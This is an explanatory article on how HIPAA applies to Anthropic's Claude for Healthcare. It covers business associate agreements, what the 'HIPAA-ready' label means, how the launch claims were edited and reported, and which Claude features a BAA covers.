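# Claude for Healthcare: what "HIPAA-ready" and the promise not to train on patient data mean

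## What is HIPAA, and what did Anthropic launch in January 2026?

Claude for Healthcare is a set of tools that lets hospitals, insurers and health technology companies use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for medical and administrative work. Anthropic launched it on 11 January 2026, along with a way for individual subscribers in the United States to connect their medical records to Claude. The company called its products for organisations "HIPAA-ready" and said that it does not train its models on users' health data. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the federal law behind US rules on the privacy of medical records. It applies to only some of the organisations that hold such records.

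Privacy was a side matter when Congress passed the act. The Congressional Research Service, in *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), lists the act's main aims as making health insurance easier to get and keep and fighting waste and fraud, with a further part on standardising electronic paperwork. Congress gave itself three years to write a separate privacy law but did not, so the job fell to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which published the Privacy Rule in December 2000 and the Security Rule in 2003. The HITECH Act of 2009 added a duty to report breaches and made contractors directly liable. HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces these rules. It can impose civil fines and refers criminal cases to the Department of Justice.

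### Whom HIPAA binds and what it protects

The organisations that HIPAA binds directly are called "covered entities": health plans, health care clearinghouses, and health care providers that bill electronically. HHS counts medical and dental insurers, Medicare, Medicaid and most employers' group plans as health plans, but not car insurers or workers' compensation insurers, even though they pay medical bills. Clearinghouses translate billing data from one format to another, usually between a provider and an insurer. HIPAA covers a provider of any size once it sends certain standard transactions electronically, such as insurance claims or eligibility inquiries, either itself or through a billing service. A provider that uses email but sends none of these transactions electronically is not covered.

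A contractor that handles patient information for a covered entity is a "business associate". Typical examples are firms that process claims, analyse data or do billing. Their subcontractors also count, and large cloud providers can too. An AI company becomes a business associate when it processes identifiable patient records on a hospital's behalf.

The rules protect "protected health information", or PHI. This is information about a person's past, present or future health, the care they receive or payment for that care. It must also identify the person, or give a reasonable basis for doing so, and be held or transmitted by a covered entity or business associate. The Privacy Rule covers PHI in any medium, from a database entry to a spoken remark at a nurses' station. Employment records that a hospital keeps on its own staff are not PHI.

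Data can also stop being PHI if it is de-identified. An organisation can do this by removing 18 listed identifiers, such as names and email addresses, provided it does not know that what remains could still identify someone. Or it can have a statistical expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA does not restrict how de-identified data is used.

### The three rules

Under the Privacy Rule, a covered entity may not use or disclose PHI unless the rule permits or requires it, or the patient authorises it in writing. But a hospital needs no authorisation to use PHI for treatment, payment or "health care operations", which include quality assessment, audits, business planning and de-identifying data. The Congressional Research Service counts twelve further public-interest purposes, including research, public health and law enforcement, each with its own conditions.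 A hospital can therefore pass records to a billing firm, or to an AI contractor doing comparable work, without asking each patient first.

The rule also gives patients the right to see their records, get copies, ask for corrections and ask for an account of certain disclosures. In November 2026, HHS issued a revision of the Privacy Rule that cuts the time for answering a request from 30 days to 15 and makes transfers to personal health apps free (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The 30-day limit still applies for now. The revision takes effect on 19 January 2027, and the compliance date is 19 July 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*).

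The Security Rule is narrower, since it applies only to PHI in electronic form. It requires three sorts of safeguard, which HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule* sets out in detail:

- Administrative safeguards include a security official, staff training, plans for emergencies and, before anything else, a thorough analysis of the risks to the data.
- Physical safeguards govern who can get at buildings, workstations and storage media.
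- Technical safeguards include access controls, logs of activity, checks on users' identity and protection of data in transit.

The rule lets each organisation choose measures that are reasonable for its size, systems, budget and the risks it has found, rather than prescribing particular products or settings. The organisation must review those measures as circumstances change. Two hospitals can therefore run the same software differently and both comply. HHS has proposed a stricter version, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), it has moved the target date for the final text from May 2026 to July 2027, so the existing rule remains in force.

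The Breach Notification Rule sets out what organisations must do after a breach of patient data. Any use or disclosure that the Privacy Rule does not allow counts as a breach by default, with a few exceptions, such as for good-faith mistakes. The organisation can rebut this presumption by showing a low probability that the data were compromised. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* lists the factors it must weigh: how sensitive and identifiable the data were, who received them, whether that person actually viewed them, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk. If the organisation cannot rebut the presumption, the covered entity must tell the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also tell HHS, and the news media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state. A business associate must notify the covered entity,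 also within 60 days at most. These duties do not apply if the data were encrypted to the standard HHS specifies.

### One lab result in different hands

Suppose a hospital laboratory measures a patient's blood sugar and files the result under her name. The result is PHI, and all three rules apply to it. They still apply when the hospital sends the result to its billing contractor, because the contractor is a business associate.

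Now the patient asks the hospital to send the same result to a health app she has chosen. HHS explains that once the app receives the data at her direction, HIPAA no longer protects the app's copy if the app's maker is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. The hospital's own copy remains PHI, but the hospital is not liable under HIPAA if the app later suffers a breach. The hospital generally may not refuse the transfer because it distrusts the app. For example, HHS says the hospital may not refuse because the app will share the data for research or stores the data unencrypted.

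The outcome differs if the hospital itself supplies the app, or has someone build it on the hospital's behalf. The developer is then a business associate and the result on the patient's phone is still PHI. So the question to ask about any piece of health data is who holds it and on whose behalf. How intimate the data are does not enter into it, with a few exceptions such as psychotherapy notes, for which the Privacy Rule demands more. (The HHS guidance on apps stands only so far as it agrees with a 2020 federal court order in *Ciox Health v. Azar*. The point about independent apps follows in any case from the definitions of covered entity and business associate.)

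### What a business associate agreement must contain

HIPAA requires a written contract, called a business associate agreement (BAA), before a contractor may handle PHI. Section 164.504(e) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists what a BAA must contain, and the text is available on eCFR, the government's online edition. HHS also publishes optional sample clauses.

The agreement has to specify what the contractor may do with the data. The sample text lets the parties either list specific purposes or refer to whatever is necessary to perform the services in a separate contract. The second option is shorter, but what the BAA allows then depends on how the other contract describes the service. In either case, the agreement cannot permit a use that would violate the Privacy Rule if the hospital did it itself, with two exceptions. It may let the contractor use PHI for its own "proper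 management and administration", and it may let the contractor combine data from several customers to analyse their health care operations. HHS also advises the parties to state whether the contractor may de-identify PHI, and what it may then do with the result. This matters because HIPAA no longer limits how the data is used once it has been de-identified.

Beyond the permitted uses, the contractor must promise to:

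- use appropriate safeguards and comply with the Security Rule for electronic PHI;
- hold any subcontractor that handles the PHI to the same restrictions;
- report any use or disclosure outside the contract that it becomes aware of, including breaches;
- help the hospital meet patients' requests for copies, corrections and accounts of disclosures;
- follow the Privacy Rule wherever it carries out one of the hospital's own duties under that rule;
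- open its books and internal practices to HHS;
- return or destroy all PHI when the contract ends, if that is feasible.

A contractor that cannot feasibly return or destroy the data must keep protecting them under the terms of the contract, and may use them only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. The sample clauses include an option for contractors that need to keep some PHI for their own administration or legal duties. HHS also suggests that the parties may want a shorter deadline for reporting breaches than the rule's 60 days.

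Finally, the hospital must have the right to end the contract if the contractor violates a material term. The government can also directly penalise a business associate that uses PHI in ways its contract does not authorise or fails to secure electronic PHI.

### The launch of 11 January 2026

Anthropic timed its announcement for the start of the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference in San Francisco, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*. Less than a week earlier, its rival OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their medical records, according to TechTarget's *Claude for Healthcare launches*.

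For providers and insurers, the main novelty was a group of connectors, which are links that let Claude fetch data from another service. Anthropic added three:

- The Medicare coverage database sets out which treatments the programme pays for, nationally and in particular regions.
- ICD-10 is the standard catalogue of codes for diagnoses and procedures, on which medical billing depends.
- The National Provider Identifier Registry lists health care providers, so that staff can check a clinician's identity and credentials.

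Organisations could also use existing connectors such as PubMed, an index of more than 35 million items of biomedical literature. Anthropic released two "skills" with the connectors, which are sets of instructions and files that Claude uses for a particular task. One helps developers work with FHIR, the current standard for exchanging data between health care systems. The other is a template for reviewing prior authorisation requests, in which a doctor asks an insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

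For prior authorisation, someone at the insurer has to compare the coverage rules, the clinical guidelines and the patient's file, and Anthropic says one review can take up to several hours. With the new tools, Claude can look up the Medicare rule or the insurer's own policy, check the patient's record against the criteria, and propose a decision with supporting material for the insurer to review. TechTarget noted that Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to check such output before the organisation shares it. Anthropic suggested similar uses in appeals against denied claims and in sorting patients' messages by urgency, and it invited start-ups to build their own products on its developer platform.

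The three new databases are reference works and contain no patient files. PHI enters when an insurer or hospital gives Claude a patient's record to check, and that step requires a BAA. Anthropic made the connectors and skills available to every paying subscriber, including individuals, so having access to them does not mean a customer may put PHI into Claude.

The launch changed little about the underlying technology. "These are not new models or even new products," Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency*. His description fits Anthropic's announcement better than the article's list of features does, which includes models trained specifically for health care. The only model the announcement names is Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's general-purpose model at the time.

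The other half of the launch let US subscribers to Pro and Max, two paid plans for individuals, connect Claude to four sources of health data. HealthEx is a start-up that gathers a patient's records from different providers in one place, and Function Health arranges lab tests and helps customers interpret them. Both connections opened in beta on launch day. Links to Apple Health and Android's Health Connect, which hold fitness and health data on users' phones, followed through the Claude mobile apps. Once connected, Claude can summarise a medical history, explain a test result in plain language, look for patterns across measurements and suggest questions for a doctor's appointment. Users have to opt in and choose what to share, and they can disconnect later.

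Each half of the announcement has its own privacy statement. In the text as of November 2026, Anthropic offered providers, insurers and health technology companies a way to "use Claude for medical purposes through HIPAA-ready products". The paragraph about individuals' connected records ends with the statement on training: "We do not use users' health data to train models."

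## What does "HIPAA-ready" mean, and to whom did Anthropic apply it?

"HIPAA-ready" is a vendors' term with no legal definition. Anthropic uses it for a version of its Enterprise plan, a subscription for large organisations, that combines a BAA with "functionality, and safeguards designed to support an organization's HIPAA compliance requirements", according to its help page *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*. This version is intended for health care providers, insurers, firms that process health data, and other business associates. Customers need both the HIPAA-ready version and the BAA if they will process PHI through Claude.

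Other software companies use the phrase similarly. Adobe uses "HIPAA-Ready Services" for products that are ready to accept PHI and have extra functions that let both Adobe and its customers meet their HIPAA obligations. It has a separate label, "Health Data-Ready Services", for customers outside the health care industry who handle consumers' health data. Unlike Adobe, Anthropic did not keep consumer data out of its HIPAA label at launch.

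Anthropic has changed both its label and what the label covers. In 2024, it offered a BAA only for its API, the interface through which developers build Claude into their own software, and only to customers who qualified for zero data retention. The BAA did not cover any chat product, including the Enterprise plan. In 2025, Anthropic was using the label "HIPAA Configurable", which suggested that customers had something to configure. BAAs signed before 2 December 2025 still cover only the API, while later ones can also cover the Enterprise plan. The newer development was coverage for the chat app. API customers with a BAA could already use Claude with PHI before the January launch, so Fierce Healthcare's claim, citing executives, that the launch let health care organisations do so "for the first time" is too broad.

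### No official certificate exists

HHS does not certify software. In its cloud computing guidance, HHS answers the question of which cloud providers offer HIPAA-compliant services by saying only that the Office for Civil Rights "does not endorse, certify, or recommend specific technology or products". In an older notice, *What You Should Know About OCR HIPAA Privacy Rule Guidance Materials*, HHS responds to reports that consultants and training companies had claimed official endorsement, and states that it does not certify any person or product as "HIPAA compliant".

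Private firms sell HIPAA certificates, and buying one is legal. The Security Rule requires covered entities to evaluate their security periodically, and they may hire an outside firm to do it. But HHS does not recognise the certificate, as it explains in *Are we required to "certify" our organization's compliance*, and it can still find a violation afterwards. HHS also says that a contractor cannot offer a certificate in place of a BAA.

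Anthropic's help page "What Certifications has Anthropic obtained?" lists "HIPAA-ready configuration (BAA available)" beside ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and SOC 2. The two ISO entries are international standards for managing information security and AI, and SOC 2 is a type of auditor's report on a company's controls. Outside auditors carry out the assessments for all three, whereas the HIPAA entry means that Anthropic sells a certain configuration and will sign a contract. The words in brackets make this clear to a reader who knows what a BAA is, but a hurried buyer could easily take the entry for a fourth certificate.

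The law firm Fisher Phillips warns health care organisations about this kind of mistake in *"HIPAA Compliant" Is Not a Certification*. It says that many AI products sold as "HIPAA compliant" cannot meet the law's privacy and security standards, and that a non-compliant vendor can expose the buyer to legal liability.

### A capable product, a signed contract and a compliant organisation

A vendor that talks about HIPAA may be claiming that its product can support compliance, that it has signed a BAA, or that an organisation complies. Each can be true without the others.

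Whether a product can support compliance depends on functions such as encryption, access controls and activity logs, but these do not remove the need for a contract. HHS gives the example of a cloud company that stores only encrypted patient records, without holding the key. The company cannot read the records, but it is still a business associate and needs a BAA. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the records, but it does not stop malware from corrupting them or guarantee that doctors can reach them in an emergency.

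A BAA binds two particular parties, and a hospital needs one however secure the service is. In 2016 HHS reached a settlement with Oregon Health & Science University, which had stored the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a BAA. A vendor that handles PHI for a covered entity is a business associate, and the rules apply to it even if it refuses to sign a BAA. A vendor that did not know about the PHI has a defence if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known, unless its ignorance came from wilful neglect.

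Compliance depends on what an organisation does over time. Even with a BAA, the hospital must understand the service well enough to analyse its own risks. If the contract leaves some security settings to the hospital and the hospital neglects them, HHS will consider that in any investigation, and the vendor is not responsible for failures that are the hospital's alone. HIPAA does not require a vendor to document its security practices for customers or let them conduct an audit, so the hospital may have to trust the vendor on much of its security, although it can ask for documentation and audits in the contract.

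By Anthropic's definition, a "HIPAA-ready" product has suitable functions and a BAA on offer, but using it does not by itself make the customer compliant. *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, a help page about certain advanced models, tells organisations that they are responsible for using Anthropic's services lawfully. The Enterprise help page is worded more loosely. It says that once a customer has switched HIPAA coverage on, a checkmark in the settings confirms that the organisation "has been configured to process PHI through Claude in accordance with HIPAA". The checkmark covers only the settings, and an employee could still put a patient's file into a feature outside the BAA.

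### The edit of 7 February 2026

Anthropic first applied the label more widely than this definition allows. The original text of its launch announcement, *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences*, presented tools that let "healthcare providers, payers, and consumers" use Claude for medical purposes through HIPAA-ready products. ("Payers" are insurers and other bodies that pay for care.) But consumers have no HIPAA-ready version of Claude, because Anthropic does not let individual account holders enable HIPAA coverage. Its help page lists only organisations as the intended customers.

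The current text replaces consumers in that sentence with "health tech companies and startups". A new sentence introduces tools to help individuals understand their personal health data, without mentioning HIPAA. Anthropic wrote in a changelog at the foot of the announcement that it had edited the introduction on 7 February 2026 "to clarify that HIPAA-ready products are specific to healthcare providers and payers". It added that a separate section covers the integrations for individuals, but did not give a reason for the edit in the note.

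"Clarify" understates the change, because the original sentence clearly named consumers among the people who could use HIPAA-ready products. The sentence stood for 27 days, but Anthropic did correct the substance of the error and left a public record of the correction.

The changelog mentions only providers and payers, while the new sentence also includes health technology companies and start-ups. How relevant the label is to these firms depends on whom they work for. A start-up that uses Claude to draft visit notes for a clinic is the clinic's business associate, so it needs a BAA with Anthropic, which acts as its subcontractor. A start-up that sells a symptom diary directly to the public is usually not bound by HIPAA, and building the diary on a HIPAA-ready service would not give its users any rights under HIPAA.

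### How the claim travelled

On launch day, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Adds Features for Doctors, Patients in Health Push* (2026) described an offering that was "compliant" with HIPAA and that hospitals, medical providers and consumers could use for protected health data. This goes further than Anthropic's announcement, because it replaces "ready" with "compliant" and implies that HIPAA would protect consumers' data inside Claude. A library abstract of the Bloomberg story, Ghaffary (2026), *Anthropic Adds Features for Doctors, Patients in Health Care Push*, also describes HIPAA-compliant features for consumers.

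Some of the reporters' wording had a basis in Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic's text at the time also referred to consumers, and Eric Kauderer-Abrams of Anthropic told Fierce Healthcare that "we're offering our solutions in a HIPAA-compliant way". The quote alone doesn't show that he was talking about organisations that build applications on Claude. In the same interview, he stressed that Anthropic was concentrating on business customers rather than consumers.

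Other outlets kept varying amounts of the original sentence. Femtech Insider repeated it almost word for word, while PYMNTS's *Anthropic Increases Healthcare Focus With New Claude Program* described "HIPAA-ready products" for providers, patients and payers. eWeek's *Anthropic Shows Caring Side With Claude for Healthcare Launch* (2026) also included patients among those who would deal with medical data through "HIPAA-ready infrastructure". *Anthropic Launches Claude for Healthcare With HIPAA-Ready AI Tools* (Coleman, 2026) used "HIPAA-ready" in the headline and "HIPAA-compliant" in the summary beneath it, as if the two terms were interchangeable.

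Some outlets were more careful, so the narrower and more accurate reading circulated from the start alongside the broad one. IT Brief UK's *Anthropic expands Claude AI tools for health & trials* (2026) listed consumers among the intended users but attributed the label to the company, referring to "what Anthropic calls HIPAA-ready products". CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*, published in February, also included consumers but didn't mention HIPAA. SiliconANGLE (2026) connected the HIPAA-ready infrastructure with the offering for providers, and Fierce Healthcare limited it to enterprise customers.

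Anthropic's product page, *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, uses yet another wording: "Claude is built on HIPAA-ready infrastructure". The phrase describes the systems Claude runs on, whereas a BAA covers particular services for a particular customer. The page ends by listing Claude for Enterprise and the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers, as ways for health care customers to get Claude. But it also advertises Function, HealthEx, Apple Health and Android Health Connect as data partners. Those are the four sources Anthropic connected for individual subscribers, whose accounts have no BAA. A patient reading the page could reasonably suppose that the HIPAA label applies to those connections.

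### Whether the label misleads

CyberScoop's *Your AI doctor doesn't have to follow the same privacy rules* presents criticism of such labels. Sara Geoghegan, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said many companies call themselves HIPAA compliant when they mean that HIPAA does not regulate them. Carter Groome, chief executive of the consulting firm First Health Advisory, said companies that claim full compliance are trying to "give the consumer a false sense of trust". He also doubted that their security promises are more than company policy, since HIPAA does not require them.

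Both were speaking about AI health products in general, and the article moves between services for individuals and services for organisations, though the criticism does not apply equally to both. The article also reports that Anthropic does not claim Claude for Healthcare follows HIPAA, and quotes the "HIPAA-ready infrastructure" line as evidence. That is a fair reading of the product page, though Kauderer-Abrams's remark about a "HIPAA-compliant way" comes close to claiming it.

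Most of this argument fails for a hospital or insurer with a BAA in force. Groome and Andrew Crawford, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, are right that an AI company is almost certainly not a covered entity, but Anthropic is the customer's business associate. That makes it directly liable to HHS, and it would remain liable if it changed its company policy.

The "HIPAA-ready" label still covers more than the business associate agreement (BAA) does. A standard Enterprise plan has no BAA until the customer activates one, and even then the BAA excludes some features. Anthropic lists skills, and sending data to third parties through connectors, as available but not covered. Connectors and skills were the main features Anthropic launched for providers and insurers in January. The BAA therefore doesn't cover running the prior authorisation skill on a patient's file, although Anthropic's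 announcement describes checking patient records "in a HIPAA-ready manner". To stay covered, an insurer would have to do the review in ordinary chat, without the skill.

For consumers, the criticism of the original announcement is largely right. HIPAA has no procedure for a private person to obtain a BAA for her own records, and Anthropic doesn't offer one. The label therefore gave individual subscribers no legal protection, and Geoghegan is right that the company had no HIPAA obligations towards them. Their protection comes from Anthropic's terms and from consumer law. It is harder to say whether the sentence misled subscribers, because neither Geoghegan nor Groome points to anyone who relied on it, but the Bloomberg story does show that a careful news organisation could misunderstand it.

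A company that uses HIPAA's name but is not covered by the law does not have to honour the rights it gives patients. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, made a similar argument to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. She urged it to give businesses clearer statements about the use of "HIPAA compliant" and similar wording as an unfair and deceptive practice.

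Neither version of the announcement properly describes providers who use the wrong plan. A small medical practice may be a covered entity, but it cannot enable HIPAA coverage on Claude's Team plan, and neither can a doctor on a personal Pro account. Both are "healthcare providers" in the sense of Anthropic's edited sentence, but no BAA applies if either puts a patient's record into Claude on those plans.

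## What must a hospital or insurer do before patient data may go into Claude?

An insurer that wants its staff to use members' medical records in the Claude app must buy an Enterprise plan, accept Anthropic's BAA and turn on HIPAA coverage in the settings. Until it has done all three, no BAA applies, no matter how much it pays for the plan. After that, staff may put PHI only into features the BAA covers, although the app will still include several features it doesn't cover.

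### Switching HIPAA coverage on

Customers used to have to apply for a business associate agreement (BAA). In April 2026, Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* still described a review of each applicant's compliance and intended use, after which the company "may" provide a BAA. On 14 July 2026, Anthropic made the process self-service for both the Enterprise plan and the API. Enterprise plans had been on sale online since February, so an eligible clinic can now open an account and get a binding BAA without speaking to anyone at the company.

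Only the Primary Owner, the most senior administrator of the customer's Claude account, can complete the process. Anthropic sets out these steps:

1. Sign in, open "Data and privacy" in the organisation settings and go to the HIPAA section.
2. Click "Enable".
3. Download and review the BAA.
4. Download and review the Implementation Guide, Anthropic's manual for customers that HIPAA binds.
5. Click "Accept and enable HIPAA", which counts as accepting the contract.

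Some customers will find the "Enable" button greyed out and must ask Anthropic's support team for help. Coverage starts only when a checkmark appears in the settings.

The process is quick, but the customer cannot reverse the decision from the settings. Enabling HIPAA also resets some of the organisation's other settings to their defaults. The self-service BAA is a standard text that the customer cannot modify. A hospital that wants different terms, such as a shorter deadline for reporting breaches, would have to negotiate with Anthropic, which describes that route only in its instructions for the API.

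The BAA covers only the "organisation" that accepted it, by which Anthropic means one Claude account and its members. A hospital group with separate accounts for its clinics and its research institute therefore needs to accept the BAA in each account that will handle PHI.

Developers who build Claude into their own software go through a similar process in the Claude Console, the website where they manage their API accounts. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, an administrator with the right permission downloads both documents and accepts the BAA as the organisation's authorised legal representative. The acceptance applies to the exact version downloaded. Coverage starts immediately, and administrators can't turn it off. Anthropic's help page on BAAs still tells API customers to contact the company after signing to have the service turned on. The Console instructions and the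 July release note don't include this step, so the help page is probably out of date on this point.

### What the Implementation Guide demands

Anthropic treats the Implementation Guide as the authoritative list of which features the BAA covers. The guide is not public, and readers have to request access, which Anthropic grants automatically if their email domain matches an existing customer's. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from vendors. Steinlin, in *Claude's HIPAA BAA and what it doesn't cover*, gives one of the fullest accounts, based on the version of 16 July 2026. He works for Aptible, which sells a gateway that carries AI traffic under Aptible's own BAA, so he has a commercial reason to stress the gaps in Anthropic's. But he cites particular provisions for his main points, and anyone with access to the documents can check them.

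Steinlin reports that section D.7 of the BAA requires customers to follow the guide, and that data submitted in any other way does not count as PHI under the BAA. A hospital that breaks the guide's rules could therefore lose the contract's protection for the data it mishandled. The clause can't change HIPAA's own definition of PHI, but it would make it harder for the hospital to hold Anthropic to its contractual promises.

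Customers may not use Claude Enterprise for diagnosis, treatment, or direct interactions between patients and providers. Steinlin points out that HIPAA doesn't require these limits, and he thinks Anthropic added them to protect itself from malpractice-like claims. They seem to conflict with Anthropic's suggestion at the launch that care teams use Claude to sort patients' messages by urgency. Deciding which patient with chest pain gets a call first is close to clinical judgement, even if sorting an inbox may be administrative work. A hospital planning to use Claude this way would want Anthropic's written view on whether it is allowed.

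Customers may use Claude for charting, billing, coding, claims processing and clinical research on three conditions. They must test Claude's accuracy on their own tasks, confirm that the use is lawful, and let only trained staff with the appropriate licences or certificates do the work.

Before giving employees access, the customer must also train them in handling PHI and in Claude's limitations. It must set up user authentication, lock accounts after failed logins, log off idle users and periodically review who has access to what. Anthropic keeps no separate backup of the customer's PHI, so the customer must also plan for emergency access.

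Two of the details Steinlin describes would be easy to miss:

- PHI may appear in chats, attachments and project names, but not in user profiles, workspace names, the names of skills, billing details or support requests. An employee who sends Anthropic's support team a screenshot with a patient's name on it has broken the rule.
- Permissions add up across groups. If an administrator creates a restricted group for staff who handle PHI, and one of them also belongs to a less restricted group, that person gets the wider access.

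Steinlin also says that Anthropic keeps audit logs for only a year, so the customer must export them and store them for the six years HIPAA requires. Anthropic now states a six-year retention period for its Activity Feed, a log available through its Compliance API. Either the company has lengthened the period since July or the two figures describe different records. A hospital should find out which is true before relying on Anthropic's copy.

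### Which features the BAA covers

Anthropic sorts features into three classes: covered, available but not covered, and disabled. The table, based on Anthropic's public lists, shows each feature's class in early December 2026 for a customer that has enabled HIPAA. If the lists differ from the Implementation Guide, the guide applies.

| Feature | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Covered | None specific to the feature |
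| Projects and artifacts in chat | Covered | Excludes published artifacts and projects in other products |
| Web search, Research and voice | Covered | None specific to the feature |
| File creation and code execution in chat | Covered | Excludes network access and external websites |
| Connectors and Enterprise Search | Available but not covered | The BAA excludes sending data to third parties |
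| Skills | Available but not covered | Off until an Owner turns them on |
| Claude in Chrome | Available but not covered | Off until an Owner turns it on |
| Cowork in the desktop app | Covered with an extra configuration | Otherwise available but not covered |
| Cowork in the cloud | Available but not covered | Disabled if the customer applies the extra configuration |
| Claude Code in the terminal or desktop app | Covered with the extra configuration or with ZDR | Otherwise available but not covered |
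| Claude Docs and Claude Slides (beta) | Disabled | Not yet available to HIPAA-ready organisations |
| API: Messages, including prompt caching, structured outputs and web search | Covered | Needs a HIPAA-ready API organisation |
| API: batch processing, Files, Skills, code execution and web fetch | Disabled | The API rejects the request |
| API: connections to outside tools (MCP) | Not covered | Anthropic's pages conflict on whether the API blocks them |

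Artifacts are documents or small programs that Claude builds alongside a conversation. Enterprise Search searches a company's connected sources, and Claude in Chrome works inside the user's web browser. Cowork does multi-step tasks with the user's files, while Claude Code does the same for programmers. MCP is the technical standard that connectors use.

Features that are not covered but that staff can still open need the most attention. Anthropic makes the account's administrators, called Owners, responsible for how their staff use connectors, skills and Claude in Chrome. It also tells Owners to warn members about uncovered features that they can use without anyone's permission.

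The API relies less on people to follow the rules. If a HIPAA-ready organisation sends a request that uses a disabled feature, Anthropic's system returns an error naming the feature. However, the API doesn't block some features that the BAA doesn't cover, such as the browser use tool. Developers must also keep patient data out of certain parts of a covered request. With structured outputs, a developer supplies a template for Claude's answer, and Anthropic stores the template separately, without the protection it gives to prompts and responses. A template may therefore have a field called "diagnosis", but it must not contain an actual patient's name.

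A feature that HIPAA customers can use in the app may be unavailable to them in the API. In an Enterprise chat under the BAA, Claude can run code on a patient's spreadsheet as long as the code doesn't use the network, but the API disables code execution for HIPAA customers. A software team building on the API for a hospital can't assume its product will be allowed to do everything the hospital does in the app.

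Anthropic's pages are sometimes inconsistent. The help page about BAAs lists connections to outside MCP servers as usable but not covered, while the developer documentation lists the API's MCP connector as blocked. One table on the help page describes Claude Design, a beta product, as unavailable to HIPAA-ready organisations, and another says an Owner can turn it on. A page about zero data retention still gives web search as an example of a feature outside the BAA, although both of Anthropic's coverage lists now include it. Despite these conflicts, it is still unsafe to use PHI with a feature that the guide leaves out. Because of them, a compliance officer should keep a dated copy of the guide rather than rely on a help page.

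### Zero data retention and the 30-day rule

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, Anthropic does not store prompts or answers once it has returned the answer. It may still keep data to meet legal requirements, and may keep material for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. It also keeps the results of its safety checks.

Customers can now use the API under a BAA with either ZDR or HIPAA readiness, but a single API organisation can't have both. Under HIPAA readiness, Anthropic may retain some data, which it protects with encryption, access controls and audit logs. HIPAA doesn't require a contractor to delete data at once. The two options also treat unsuitable features differently. For example, if a developer sends a batch of records for overnight processing, Anthropic will accept it under ZDR but keep it under its ordinary rules, while a HIPAA-ready organisation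 will get an error.

On the Enterprise plan, ZDR is available only for Claude Code, and only to customers whom Anthropic approves. It is not available for Enterprise chat, where chats, files and projects are kept for the retention period the customer sets, unless a user deletes them sooner.

The choice between the two arrangements affects which models a hospital can use. Anthropic requires 30-day retention, which it says is part of its safety work, for what it calls Covered Models. These include Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their later versions. "Covered" here does not refer to coverage under the BAA. A hospital can use Covered Models with PHI in Enterprise chat or through a HIPAA-ready API organisation, provided Anthropic has made the model available to it. A hospital that chose ZDR gets an error if it tries to use one, unless Anthropic has expressly authorised the use.

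ZDR customers can partly get round this by turning on 30-day retention for one workspace, a subdivision of their API account, and using Covered Models there while the rest of the account stays under ZDR. But Anthropic warns that the BAA does not cover that workspace, so PHI must stay out of it. ZDR customers may therefore have to do their patient work on other models or set up a second, HIPAA-ready organisation.

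### The extra step for Claude Code and Cowork

Claude Code and Cowork need a separate configuration to come under the BAA, even after HIPAA is enabled on an Enterprise plan. The Primary Owner has to apply it to both products once Anthropic's account team has made it available. Anthropic currently offers it only to organisations that have an account team, so a small clinic that bought its plan online may be unable to get it.

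The configuration covers sessions that run on an employee's computer, in the terminal or in Claude's desktop app. It disables cloud sessions, remote control from a phone, public links to artifacts, and Claude's ability to fetch web pages or operate the screen. Like the main HIPAA setting, it is permanent, so the Primary Owner can't remove it.

The BAA doesn't cover Anthropic's extensions for the VS Code and JetBrains code editors, even though they also run on the employee's machine and receive the configuration. It also doesn't cover Claude Code when a company routes it through a cloud provider or a gateway. Two programmers could therefore put the same patient file into what looks like the same tool, with the BAA covering only one of them.

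"Covered" means only that the BAA applies. The covered features include a mode in which Claude Code acts without asking for the usual approvals, and Anthropic lets the customer decide whether to allow it. Some data are also stored outside Anthropic's systems. For example, the memory that Claude Code and Cowork keep about a project remains on the employee's computer until someone deletes it, so the hospital's risk analysis has to include that computer.

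### Reaching Claude through Microsoft, Amazon or Google

Many hospitals already buy computing from a large cloud provider and would rather use Claude there. Whose BAA the hospital needs depends on which company handles the data.

To use Claude with patient data on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models, a hospital or insurer must have a business associate agreement (BAA) with Anthropic and ask its account team to enable the HIPAA configuration on its Azure subscription. This applies whether Anthropic or Microsoft hosts the model. Some features, such as the Compliance API, are unavailable. The arrangement is fairly new, as an earlier version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* stated that HIPAA readiness was not available on Foundry.

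In March 2026 a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Rajeswari (2026), told a customer using Anthropic and other models through Foundry that Azure's own BAA applied automatically, without a separate request for each model. Anthropic's current instructions require more. A forum answer is weak evidence of what a contract covers, and a hospital that relied on this one should check whether it has a BAA with Anthropic.

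Amazon offers Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. With Bedrock, Amazon handles the data and Anthropic's BAA does not apply. AWS's *HIPAA Eligible Services*, updated in July 2026, includes Bedrock, but customers must sign a BAA with AWS before using any listed service with PHI. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the data and does not offer HIPAA readiness. A hospital with an AWS agreement could therefore choose the service without HIPAA readiness by mistake.

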